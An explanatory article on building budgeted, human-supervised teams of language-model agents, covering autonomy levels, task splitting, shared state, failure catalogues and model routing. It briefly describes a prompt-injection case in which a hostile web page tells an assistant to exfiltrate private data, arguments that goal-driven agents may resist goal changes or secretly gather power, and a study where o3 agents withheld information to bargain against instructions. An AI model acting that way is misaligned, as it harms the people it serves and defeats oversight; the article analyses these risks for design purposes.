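# Teams of limited-autonomy language-model agents with budgets and human supervision

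## What is a limited-autonomy agent team, and why build one?

A limited-autonomy agent team is a group of AI agents that work on one task for the same person or organisation. Each agent has a small part of the task, a restricted set of tools, a spending limit and a short list of decisions it may take without asking. People set these limits and review some or all of the work. Such teams fix software bugs, for example, or gather and compare research.

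A practical reason to build a limited-autonomy agent team is that several agents can work at the same time, and a cheap model can take the easy parts. A safety reason is that an agent with a narrow job and few permissions can do less damage when it goes wrong. These benefits are largely independent, so a team can achieve one without the other.

### From a language model to a team

A large language model is a program that developers train on a vast body of text, first to predict the next word and then to follow instructions. It reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*, so a page of 3,500 characters is roughly 1,000 tokens. Providers charge by the token. The context window, which serves as the model's working memory, is the most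 text the model can take into account at once. Text outside the window doesn't affect the model's output, except through what the model learned in training.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it inside a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and lets it act. Liu (2026) describes this loop in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions and the history so far. The model replies, and the reply may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out if the rules allow, and adds the result to the history. The model then reads the longer history and replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request or the harness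 reaches its limit on the number of rounds. Every harness Liu reviewed had such a limit. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts.

The loop makes agents expensive because the model rereads the growing history in each round. Manus, a company that runs agents commercially, reported feeding its models about 100 tokens for every token they wrote. The loop also changes what a model can do. Liu recounts an early demonstration on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% when it answered in one go and 95.1% inside an iterative loop, higher than GPT-4 scored in a single pass. Both models are long obsolete, but WildClawBench, a more recent test, also found that results on the same tasks change when the harness changes.

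An agent that calls a search engine or a calculator is still one agent, because the tool does a fixed job and returns a result. A team begins when an agent calls another agent, which has its own loop, its own context window and some freedom to choose its next step. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* compares two arrangements in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that both count as teams here. In one, a main agent starts "subagents" that do a focused job and report back to it. In the other, which is experimental and off by default, a lead agent creates teammates that share a task list, claim work from it and send messages to each other directly.

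Either version mainly adds separate context windows. An agent working on one bug does not have to carry the transcripts from eleven others. But it also does not have the other agents' findings unless somebody passes them on, which uses tokens. Anthropic warns that its agent teams use significantly more tokens than a single session, and recommends a single session or subagents for sequential work, edits to the same file, or work with many dependencies.

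### Four limits

Limited autonomy consists of four restrictions. The sub-task limit defines what the agent works on, such as one bug report rather than the general state of the code. The tool limit defines what it can access or change. The budget caps the tokens, money, time or tool calls it may use. The decision limit defines which decisions it may make alone and which it must refer to a person or the lead agent.

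How firm a limit is depends on how it is enforced. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, distinguishes hard constraints, such as a permission system or a fixed allowance of computation, from soft ones, such as a penalty that discourages the agent from heavy resource use. An instruction in the prompt to spend no more than $5 is softer still, because it works only if the model follows it. A harness can enforce the same limit by stopping the agent at $5, whether or not the model complies.

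The clearest reason to use more than one agent is to limit the tools each one has. Hyland and colleagues describe an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. A hostile web page could instruct the assistant to send the private data away. Removing any one of the three abilities stops the attack, but the job may need all of them. A team can divide the abilities so that the agent reading the web page has no private data to leak. This protects the data only if the agents do not relay the hostile instruction to one another.

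The most widely used vocabulary for the decision limit comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
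| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but does not take them unasked | Plans and runs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan, and takes over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Approves or refuses, and supplies what is missing, such as a password |
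| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the logs, and can switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues apply all five levels to the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts a plan, revises it after the user's comments and asks which literature deserves a closer look. At level 4 it shows the plan without waiting for comments, picks a format for the report and asks only for a yes or no. At level 5 it delivers the finished report. Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same throughout to show that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a very capable agent can run at level 1.

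Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" more narrowly than it is used in "limited autonomy". They separate it from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. In their terms, a tool limit reduces agency, and only the decision limit directly reduces autonomy. A team needs both limits, because an approval rule gives little protection if the agent has the tools to do serious harm between approvals.

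Such graded scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The level names can mislead because different scales use the same name differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names levels after the AI's role. "Consultant" is level 2 on the Morris scale, where it refers to the AI, and level 3 on the five-level scale, where it refers to the person.

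Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent, so a single team can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. A lead agent might consult an engineer about the plan (level 3) while the agents below it come back to the lead only when they get stuck (level 4). They argue that teams work badly when every agent is at the same level. Agents all at level 1 wait for orders, while agents all at level 5 may communicate so little that people find the team hard to steer or audit.

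### The open agency model

The safety argument for dividing work in this way predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) observed that studies of very capable AI had typically assumed a rational agent pursuing a goal, and that this assumption came from an idealised picture of human decision-makers. In 2023, with language models in wide use, he turned this observation into a design called the open agency model.

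In this model, different roles handle different parts of a large undertaking. People say what they want, and generative models produce several different plans, most of which will be discarded. Other models look for faults in the plans, compare them and explain the differences. People then choose a plan, and separate agents carry it out as a set of bounded tasks, each with a schedule and a budget. The results are used to revise the plan. Drexler's follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, states that "choice is a human function", which AI supports with evaluation and explanation.

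Drexler claims that an open agency has several advantages over a single goal-driven agent. An agent with a lasting goal of its own may have reason to resist changes to that goal, whereas a planning model gets its goal from a prompt, which people can rewrite. A single agent's plan may stay inside the model, but in an open agency the plan has to be written down for the agents that carry it out, so people can read it too. An open-ended goal can make it useful for an agent to gather money and influence in secret, and a task with a deadline and a fixed budget gives it less opportunity to do so. People who hand everything to one dominant agent may get only one chance to set its goals correctly, while people who direct many smaller systems can keep correcting them.

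*Role Architectures* adds perhaps the most practical claim, that the arrangement tolerates faults. No single proposal, evaluation or action carries high stakes, and the agents act in small steps that people can review and reverse, so the team can be built from models that usually, but not always, do roughly what people intend. Developers need models that behave acceptably in particular roles, with known inputs and a restricted set of actions, rather than a model that behaves well under all possible circumstances. One capable model can fill every role, and adding a role may require only another prompt. Using the same model throughout weakens the checks somewhat, though, because a critic that shares a model with the planner may miss the same problems.

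### Objections

A developer can give a single agent a deadline, a hard cap on spending and an approval gate, or make it write down its plan first. A harness can enforce a budget equally well for one agent or twenty. Much of the comparison between teams and single agents assumes a single agent without these limits, which makes the team look better than it should. The safety of bounded tasks therefore seems to be mostly a reason to set bounds, whether or not there is a team. The team's remaining advantage is that it can separate permissions. One agent that does the whole job must hold every permission the job requires, at least at some point, while a team can be arranged so that no agent is ever given all of them.

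Readers can check what a written plan proposes, but they can't tell from the plan alone whether the model had some further purpose in proposing it. To find out, they would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity. Picking one of a few long proposals also conveys very little of what a person wants.

Companies and government departments full of decent people can pursue ends that none of their members would defend, and they can be very hard to redirect. The design of an open agency does not rule out the same problems, and there is some experimental evidence that groups of agents behave differently from their members. Hyland and colleagues, who favour bounded teams, concede that a group may be harder to predict than one model. They reply that people can log and read the messages between agents, whereas the internal activity of a large model is difficult to translate into human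 concepts. This advantage lasts only while the agents communicate through channels that people can read.

Some work is hard to divide. Hyland and colleagues give the examples of open-ended research and complex strategy, where the difficulty lies in considering many things at once, and they would route such tasks to more general agents or to people. They also point out that a lead agent with full information and full authority recreates the single powerful agent one level up, so they propose narrower mandates for lead agents, or several leads that check one another. These arguments come from a position paper, which draws more on firms, markets and living organisms than on trials of bounded teams against single agents.

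Drexler proposes the model for large undertakings that need many skills over a long period, and accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task such as playing a board game. He also acknowledges that language models can act as deceptive or power-seeking agents, since their training text is full of such characters. His argument works best when each task starts without memory of the last. But many useful tasks need stored memory, and *Role Architectures* says that keeping this memory open to inspection may be difficult and may reduce capability somewhat. Assigning roles also doesn't prevent other people from building dangerous agents without them.

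### Forty bugs, $200 and two hours

Suppose a company has 40 reported bugs in its software, $200 to spend on models, and one engineer with two hours to review the results. A cheap attempt at fixing a bug costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. An attempt with a stronger model costs $6.

All four limits apply here. Each agent receives one bug report, a private copy of the code with permission to run the tests, and a capped share of the $200. It may change its own copy freely, but it may not add anything to the company's product. The engineer, whom Feng and colleagues would call an approver, decides what to add.

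The budget averages $5 a bug, enough for five cheap attempts but not quite enough for a strong one. Strong attempts at all 40 bugs would cost $240, and the budget covers only 33 of them. One cheap attempt at every bug costs only $40 and should fix about 24. The engineer has an average of three minutes per bug. A failed attempt usually still produces a change to the code, which may look much like a successful fix. After the first $40, the engineer could therefore face 40 proposed fixes, about 16 of them wrong, with no evidence yet of which ones.

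## How is a task divided, and how do agents pass work to one another?

The 40 bugs come already divided into reports, but two reports may describe the same fault, and two fixes may change the same file. Other work arrives as a single request that someone has to split. A team therefore needs a structure, meaning a rule for which agents exchange messages and which one assembles the result. It also needs a way to hand work to an agent that has not seen the rest of the project.

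### Five structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines four structures: independent agents, a lead agent with helpers, peers that confer with one another, and a hybrid of the last two. A fifth common arrangement is a fixed sequence of agents.

Independent agents do not communicate. Each one gets the task or a part of it, works alone and sends its output to an aggregator. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. One agent's mistake can't mislead another, but nothing inside the team can catch it, so only a test or a person can keep it out of the final result. A short script could run 40 independent agents on the 40 bugs, but two of them could repair the same function in incompatible ways without finding out.

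A lead agent reads the whole task, splits it, writes an assignment for each helper and waits for their reports. It then combines the reports or sends out another round of work. Each helper sees its own assignment and the files it opens, but not the other helpers. The lead sees only what the helpers report, which is usually much less than what they did. It can reject a bad report before combining the results. It could also notice that three bug reports describe one fault and assign all three to one helper. But every helper's report takes up room in the lead's context window, and a mistake in the lead's plan goes out to every helper.

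Peers have no lead. Every agent can message every other, and they discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus, which becomes the result. In principle any peer can object to an error, but in practice the discussion can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which mutual criticism led agents to drop a correct minority view. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a larger test of the same weakness. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while decisive facts in favour of the better one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17%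 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

Discussion also uses more tokens as a team grows, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs: 45 for ten agents and 780 for forty. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that this is an upper limit, since not every pair needs to talk. They also ran software-writing teams of 1 to 32 agents and found that average token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the team grew.

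A hybrid keeps the lead and lets some helpers talk directly. Wu and colleagues propose one in which the lead assigns the work and combines the results, and two specialist helpers contact each other only where one's work depends on the other's. The agent writing a web page can ask the agent writing the database code what format a date will have, and the two can fix a mismatch before either finishes. The lead can still reject the combined result, although it may not know what its helpers agreed.

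In a fixed sequence, ordinary software determines the order in which agents work. One agent might reproduce a bug, the next write a fix, and a third test it. Each sees what the previous agent passed on, and the last one delivers the result. An error can be caught at any hand-off, but only if something checks the work there. In one sequence from the forecasting study, an early agent supplied weak evidence, and later agents turned it into a confident probability without checking it.

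Many sequences include a loop that sends failed work back to an earlier step. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, alternates between two agents. One tries to prove a statement, and if it is too hard, the other splits it into smaller statements for the first to try. The system stores a record of these smaller statements so that later runs can continue where earlier ones stopped. Without a limit on rounds, such a loop can keep using up the budget for as long as the work fails the check.

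Real teams often mix these structures, and Kim and colleagues found none that was best for every kind of task.

### What a good assignment contains

A helper usually starts without knowing what the lead knows. Osmani (2026) explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that new teammates in Claude Code's agent teams load the project's standing instructions but not the lead's conversation. Anything else they need has to be in the assignment or in a file it names. Osmani's example assigns a security review of one folder, lists the weaknesses to look for, mentions how the application stores its login tokens and calls for a severity rating for each problem. This gives the reviewer a goal, inputs and an output format. In a team with limits, the assignment also needs to specify the tools, the budget and the test for being done.

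For one of the 40 bugs, a complete assignment could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Exported files are empty when a customer's name contains an accent. Make the export work for these names. |
| Inputs | The bug report, the error log and a private copy of the code |
| Allowed tools | Read and edit the copy, and run the tests. No network access. |
| Budget | $1, enforced by the harness |
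| Expected output | The code change, a test that reproduces the bug, and a short explanation of the cause |
| Test for being done | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and all the existing tests still pass. If the money runs out first, return what was learned. |

The last row is perhaps the hardest to write well. If the agent misunderstands the bug, it can write a test for the wrong behaviour and then pass it. A test from the lead or the engineer is a stronger check, but writing one takes time or tokens.

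Osmani advises giving each agent medium-sized, self-contained tasks with a clear product at the end, because very small tasks take more work to coordinate than to do, and an agent with a very large task can work for a long time in the wrong direction. Osmani suggests five or six tasks per agent, which is a practitioner's rule of thumb rather than a measured optimum.

Ordinary software can check some hand-offs without a model. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules that check for missing fields, actions outside an agent's role, and names or values that change between one agent and the next. Such rules would catch a bug fix that arrived without its test, but they could not check whether a test was sensible.

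### Ways of sharing state

Agents that depend on each other also need shared state, a record of what the team has finished, what it is working on and what it has decided. An agent can share the full transcript of its work, which preserves every detail, but the recipients have to read all of it. If one agent in a team of 40 sent a 50,000-token transcript to each of the others, they would read almost two million tokens in total. Osmani adds that models work less well when their context fills up with irrelevant material.

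A 500-token summary would reduce that reading to under 20,000 tokens. But the agent writing the summary has to guess what the others will need. It may leave out a failed approach because it seems unimportant, and another agent may then use up tokens trying it again.

A shared repository holds the files and a history of every change. Each agent edits its own branch, a separate line of changes, and then opens a pull request, which asks to merge its work into the main version. Git, the usual software for this, detects when two changes edit the same lines, but not when changes in different files contradict each other, and it does not show what an agent intends to do next. In large teams, merging can become the bottleneck. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in earlier projects where every change went through a single queue.

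A task list or database can record those intentions. The list in Claude Code's agent teams marks each task as pending, in progress or completed, and agents cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. A lock on the file prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once. Agents have to keep the list accurate, and Osmani reports that they sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which holds up the tasks that depend on it.

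A graph of open sub-tasks also records how the task was split. Each sub-task is a point in the graph, linked to the smaller sub-tasks that would complete it. An agent looking for work can see which sub-tasks are ready and which part of the project each one serves. One of the largest agent projects of 2026 used this kind of shared state.

### The Fermat project

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics, and mathematicians expected to need years to formalise it, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof by a team of Claude agents.

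The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, DAPLab's platform, which organises a proof as a graph of statements.

The platform separates each statement from its proof. An agent posts a statement with a description in ordinary language. Another agent can then prove it outright or submit what Chen and colleagues call a proof-sketch, which proves the statement assuming that certain smaller statements are true. Lean checks that the sketch holds under that assumption, and the unproved smaller statements become open sub-tasks. When agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the larger statement as proved.

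Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, a result about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The proof-sketch derives the theorem from three main lemmas and a small connecting one. An agent can prove any of the four lemmas without loading the theorem. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so no agent can later change what a finished proof depends on. Each statement and each proof has its own file, which Lean can check separately, so agents don't have to edit the same files or wait for Lean to recheck the whole project after every change.

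The successful run began on August 7 and proved the theorem on August 17. Dozens of agents wrote about six billion tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the team to finish a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

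Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is useful or that an unproved statement is true. Agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before anyone worked on them, and caught several false ones early. They also checked the plan. On the fourth day, one agent examined a lemma that another had estimated would take a few days, and found that its proof required a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

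The evidence that the graph made the difference is a before-and-after comparison within one project, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. Other arrangements can also work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof with a database and Git. Still, the reported failure was a loss of shared state, which the platform addressed directly.

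Mathematics in Lean is unusually well suited to passing work between agents, because an agent can build on another agent's theorem without trusting that agent. Lean has already checked every step of the proof, whereas software tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include. A graph could show the bug-fixing team which fixes depend on which, but it could not make those fixes as safe to build on as Lean theorems.

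### How hand-offs fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used catalogue of failures. Experts read 150 traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a run, and defined 14 kinds of failure. Annotators who applied the definitions separately agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. The table gives each kind's share of all the failures found.

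| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** |
| Repeats steps already finished | 15.7% |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Disobeys its role specification | 1.5% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.3%** |
| Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
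| Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholds information | 0.85% |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** |
| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Verifies partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| Ends too early | 6.2% |

Few of these are ordinary communication failures, since withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3%. An agent working alone can also repeat steps, miss its stopping point or act against its own reasoning, so the shares don't measure how much teamwork adds to the risk. They suggest clear assignments matter, because an agent that disobeys its task, fails to ask about an ambiguity or doesn't know when to stop may have received poor instructions. Cemri and colleagues tried better prompts and different structures in two of the systems, which helped somewhat but left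 many failures.

The most frequent failures are not necessarily the most harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to runs of newer models and found that incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The types of failure also depend on how a team shares state. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, lost history and restarted conversations assume a shared process and do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. Teams with separate contexts have other problems, such as a lead agent that delegates work and never integrates the result.

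Some models withhold information even when there is no penalty for sharing it, though withholding may be rare in that catalogue. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents running the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Over 20 rounds, agents could request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks. Sending carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and every agent was instructed to maximize the group's total revenue. The best policy was to request every piece needed, send every piece requested and submit finished tasks immediately. A program following this policy completed 204 tasks on average.

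Teams running OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and teams running the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, at 79%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. When the software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. About 39% of its written reasoning contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain, and one o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

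The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It had answered about 95% of requests in ordinary runs, but its score fell to 17% when the software made the requests. The volume of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case this part of the test measures more than willingness to help.

Two simple remedies helped. Paying the sender a small bonus for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the three-step policy raised it by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Hiding the other agents' revenues helped o3 a little but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, possibly because Claude used that information to coordinate. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But telling agents to send each requested item as soon as the request arrives probably still works better than telling them to cooperate.

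Sharing files is harder than sharing facts, because one agent's change can break another's. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had a forum and a repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, but few were merged. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

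Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, largely because they rarely worked on the same files. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in the files it touched. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared files. The results changed little whether the instructions let agents form their own teams, prescribed the types of team or appointed one agent as chief executive. Every version of the game was bad, so a high merge rate is evidence that the agents' changes fitted together but not that they were worth making.

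Identical agents can also collide because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Assigning the work before the agents start avoids such collisions. For the 40 bugs, that could mean grouping the reports by the files they are likely to affect and giving each group to one agent, although less of the work would then run in parallel.

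## How does a team decide which agent or model takes a sub-task?

After grouping the 40 bug reports by file, the team still has to choose an agent for each bug and a model for that agent to run on. An attempt costs $1 or $6 depending on the model, so the choice of model largely determines the bill. Whatever makes this choice is called a router, and it may be a few lines of ordinary software, a small trained model or one of the agents.

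### Choosing before the work starts

The simplest router is a fixed rule, whose conditions a developer writes in advance and the harness checks against each sub-task. A bug report about the login page might go to the agent with access to the login code, and one about a misspelt button to the cheap model. The rule uses only what is in the report, such as a label or a file name, so applying it takes almost no computation. It goes wrong when the label is a poor guide to difficulty, since a bug that a customer calls minor may come from a fault in how the whole program stores dates.

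Fixed rules can also rest on wrong assumptions about the models. A more expensive model isn't always more accurate, so sending it the hardest tasks can be a mistake. In the tests reported in *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), MiniMax-M3 cost $4.14 per 1,000 questions and answered 53% of them correctly, while gpt-oss-120b cost $1.91 and answered 62.5% correctly.

Instead of writing conditions, the developer can train a small classifier to predict, from the text of a new task, which model will do well enough for the least money. The training data come from running many past tasks on every available model and recording which attempts succeeded and what they cost. RouteLLM (2024), an early example, chose between a weak and a strong model and was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *CASTER* (2026) argues that such preferences suit single chat replies better than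 the long chains of reasoning in agent work. Its own router also takes the agent's role and the work so far as input. A classifier needs many results from tasks like the new ones, and it can fail when the tasks or the models change.

A lead agent can also read the sub-task and a description of each helper, then use its judgement to pick one. This requires no training data, and the lead can use facts that a classifier would probably lack, such as which helper has just read the relevant file. But the lead needs to know accurately what each helper can do. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compare the risk of misjudging a helper to one familiar from aviation and medicine, where a senior person overestimates a junior one and the junior one doesn't object. A capable lead may give a weak helper a task that is too hard, and the helper,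 trained to follow instructions, may attempt it anyway. Each choice also uses some of the lead's tokens.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade doesn't need to predict difficulty. It gives every task to the cheap model, checks the result, and escalates the task to the strong model only if the check fails. FrugalGPT (2023) was an early version that queried models in turn until an answer passed a confidence threshold. The expected cost per task is:

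*cost* = *c* + *k* + *e* × *s*

Here *c* is the price of the cheap attempt, *k* the price of the check, *e* the chance of escalation and *s* the price of the strong attempt.

Suppose the team has a check that costs $0.50 and makes no errors. The cheap model fails on 40% of the bugs, so each bug costs $1 + $0.50 + 0.4 × $6 = $3.90 on average, or $156 for all 40. Using the strong model throughout would cost $240. A classifier that predicted every outcome correctly would reduce the total to $120, because the team would avoid 16 failed cheap attempts and 40 checks. The cascade saves money as long as fewer than 75% of the bugs escalate. Above 75%, the team spends more on cheap attempts and checks, at $1.50 per bug, than it saves on strong attempts.

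If the check accepts a quarter of the wrong fixes, only 30% of the bugs escalate, the cost falls to $3.30 per bug, and about four wrong fixes get through. The table compares this with other kinds of check, assuming every strong attempt succeeds.

| Check | Bugs escalated | Cost per bug | Total cost | Wrong fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 16 | $3.90 | $156 | 0 |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong fixes | 12 | $3.30 | $132 | 4 |
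| Accepts everything | 0 | $1.50 | $60 | 16 |
| Rejects a quarter of correct fixes | 22 | $4.80 | $192 | 0 |

The worse check looks cheaper because every wrong fix it accepts saves a $6 strong attempt, while the harm from that fix isn't on the model bill. It also looks cheaper per correct fix. The perfect check gives 40 correct fixes at $3.90 each, and the check that misses a quarter of the errors gives 36 at about $3.67 each. To compare the two, the company has to put a price on a wrong fix. The perfect check is the better buy if replacing a wrong fix with a correct one is worth more than $6, which is six minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. A check that rejects correct fixes is easier to notice because the waste shows up on the bill.

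A cascade needs a check that works on the finished output, so it suits software with thorough tests but is a poor fit for, say, a research summary. Hard tasks also take longer, because the strong model starts only after the cheap one has failed.

### Letting the working agents choose

In some teams, an agent can hand off a job partway through if it finds that another agent should finish it. It picks the other agent from a list of agents and their skills, and sends the task with a note on its findings. For example, an agent that has traced an empty export file to a database fault has more information about who should take over than the lead had when it assigned the bug.

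The weakness is that no agent has to keep an overall view. Two agents may each judge the other better suited and pass the bug back and forth while the budget runs down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods or rising fees for repeated transfers, and a small team could simply limit the number of transfers per bug. Picking each next agent during the run can still be efficient. *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a method that does this and solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems with 2.8 million tokens. An earlier system, DyLAN, solved 88% with 6.3 million.

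Bidding lets agents compete for a task before anyone starts it. The standard procedure comes from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which is much older than language models. An agent with a task to give out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Idle agents rank the announcements and bid on the most attractive. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task, and it does so immediately if a bid is good enough. The winner becomes the contractor, does the work and reports back. It may also split the task and announce the parts, becoming the manager for those.

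Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. A manager was better off with sensors of different types spread across its area, and a sensor was better off with a nearby manager, which kept communication short. Both took part in the choice, so the network could account for both considerations.

The sensors' bids contained their positions and types, which were simple facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models in which a bid gives an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources required. These are guesses about the bidder's own ability, and language models tend to be overconfident. *COALESCE* (2025) adds that language models' skills are hard to describe in a bid and that their results vary between attempts. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) criticises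 the original protocol for having no way to verify bidders' claims.

One remedy is to allow several rounds of bidding. In *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026), an agent can revise or withdraw a provisional bid after it learns more about the task, and fixed rules then check the result. Managers could also rely on past performance, although an agent might build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

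Bidding would probably add little for the 40 bugs. If 20 agents run the same cheap model with the same tools, their bids will differ mostly by chance. If each agent also reads all 40 reports, the team pays for 800 readings before it fixes anything. Bidding makes more sense when the agents have different owners, or when each has information that the manager lacks, such as its own workload.

### Experiments with learned routers

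Recent learned routers do more than pick a model. In *MasRouter*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a router to decide, for each question, how the agents should work together, what roles they should have, and which model each should use. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised cost. The router could choose among four inexpensive models from 2024 and averaged 85.9% on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The best single model averaged 80.5% when it answered directly, and the best earlier router, RouterDC, averaged 82.4%. RouteLLM and FrugalGPT did no better than the best single model. On one programming test, MasRouter cost $0.185, compared with $0.363 for an earlier method.

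The advantage looked smaller when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and harder questions. MasRouter answered 66.8% correctly at a cost of $14.15 per 1,000 questions. A single gpt-oss-120b model, told to reason step by step, answered 63.0% correctly for $1.84. MasRouter was 3.8 percentage points more accurate but cost almost eight times as much. RouterDC scored only 50.4%, far below the single model.

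Their own router, MeterRouter, reached 66.7% for $2.56. It builds a team one agent at a time. At each step it takes into account what the previous agents actually cost, then either chooses the next agent's role, model and connections or stops. Most of the benefit seems to come from the size and structure of the team, since MeterRouter lost 3.2 points when restricted to one model and at least 7 points when restricted to a fixed structure. Yue and colleagues found that the choice of model was the most important part of MasRouter, but they tested this by making each choice at random, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

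These routers were trained on questions from the same benchmarks that were later used to test them. A company's own bugs may be quite different from the questions in any benchmark. *EvoRouter* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on familiar kinds of task and on two kinds that were absent from training (writing code and logical reasoning). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

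| System | Familiar tasks | New: code | New: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Qwen3.5-397B) | 55.2 | 50.9 | 75.0 |
| RouteLLM | 51.9 | 25.1 | 68.5 |
| MasRouter | 61.5 | 34.9 | 84.5 |
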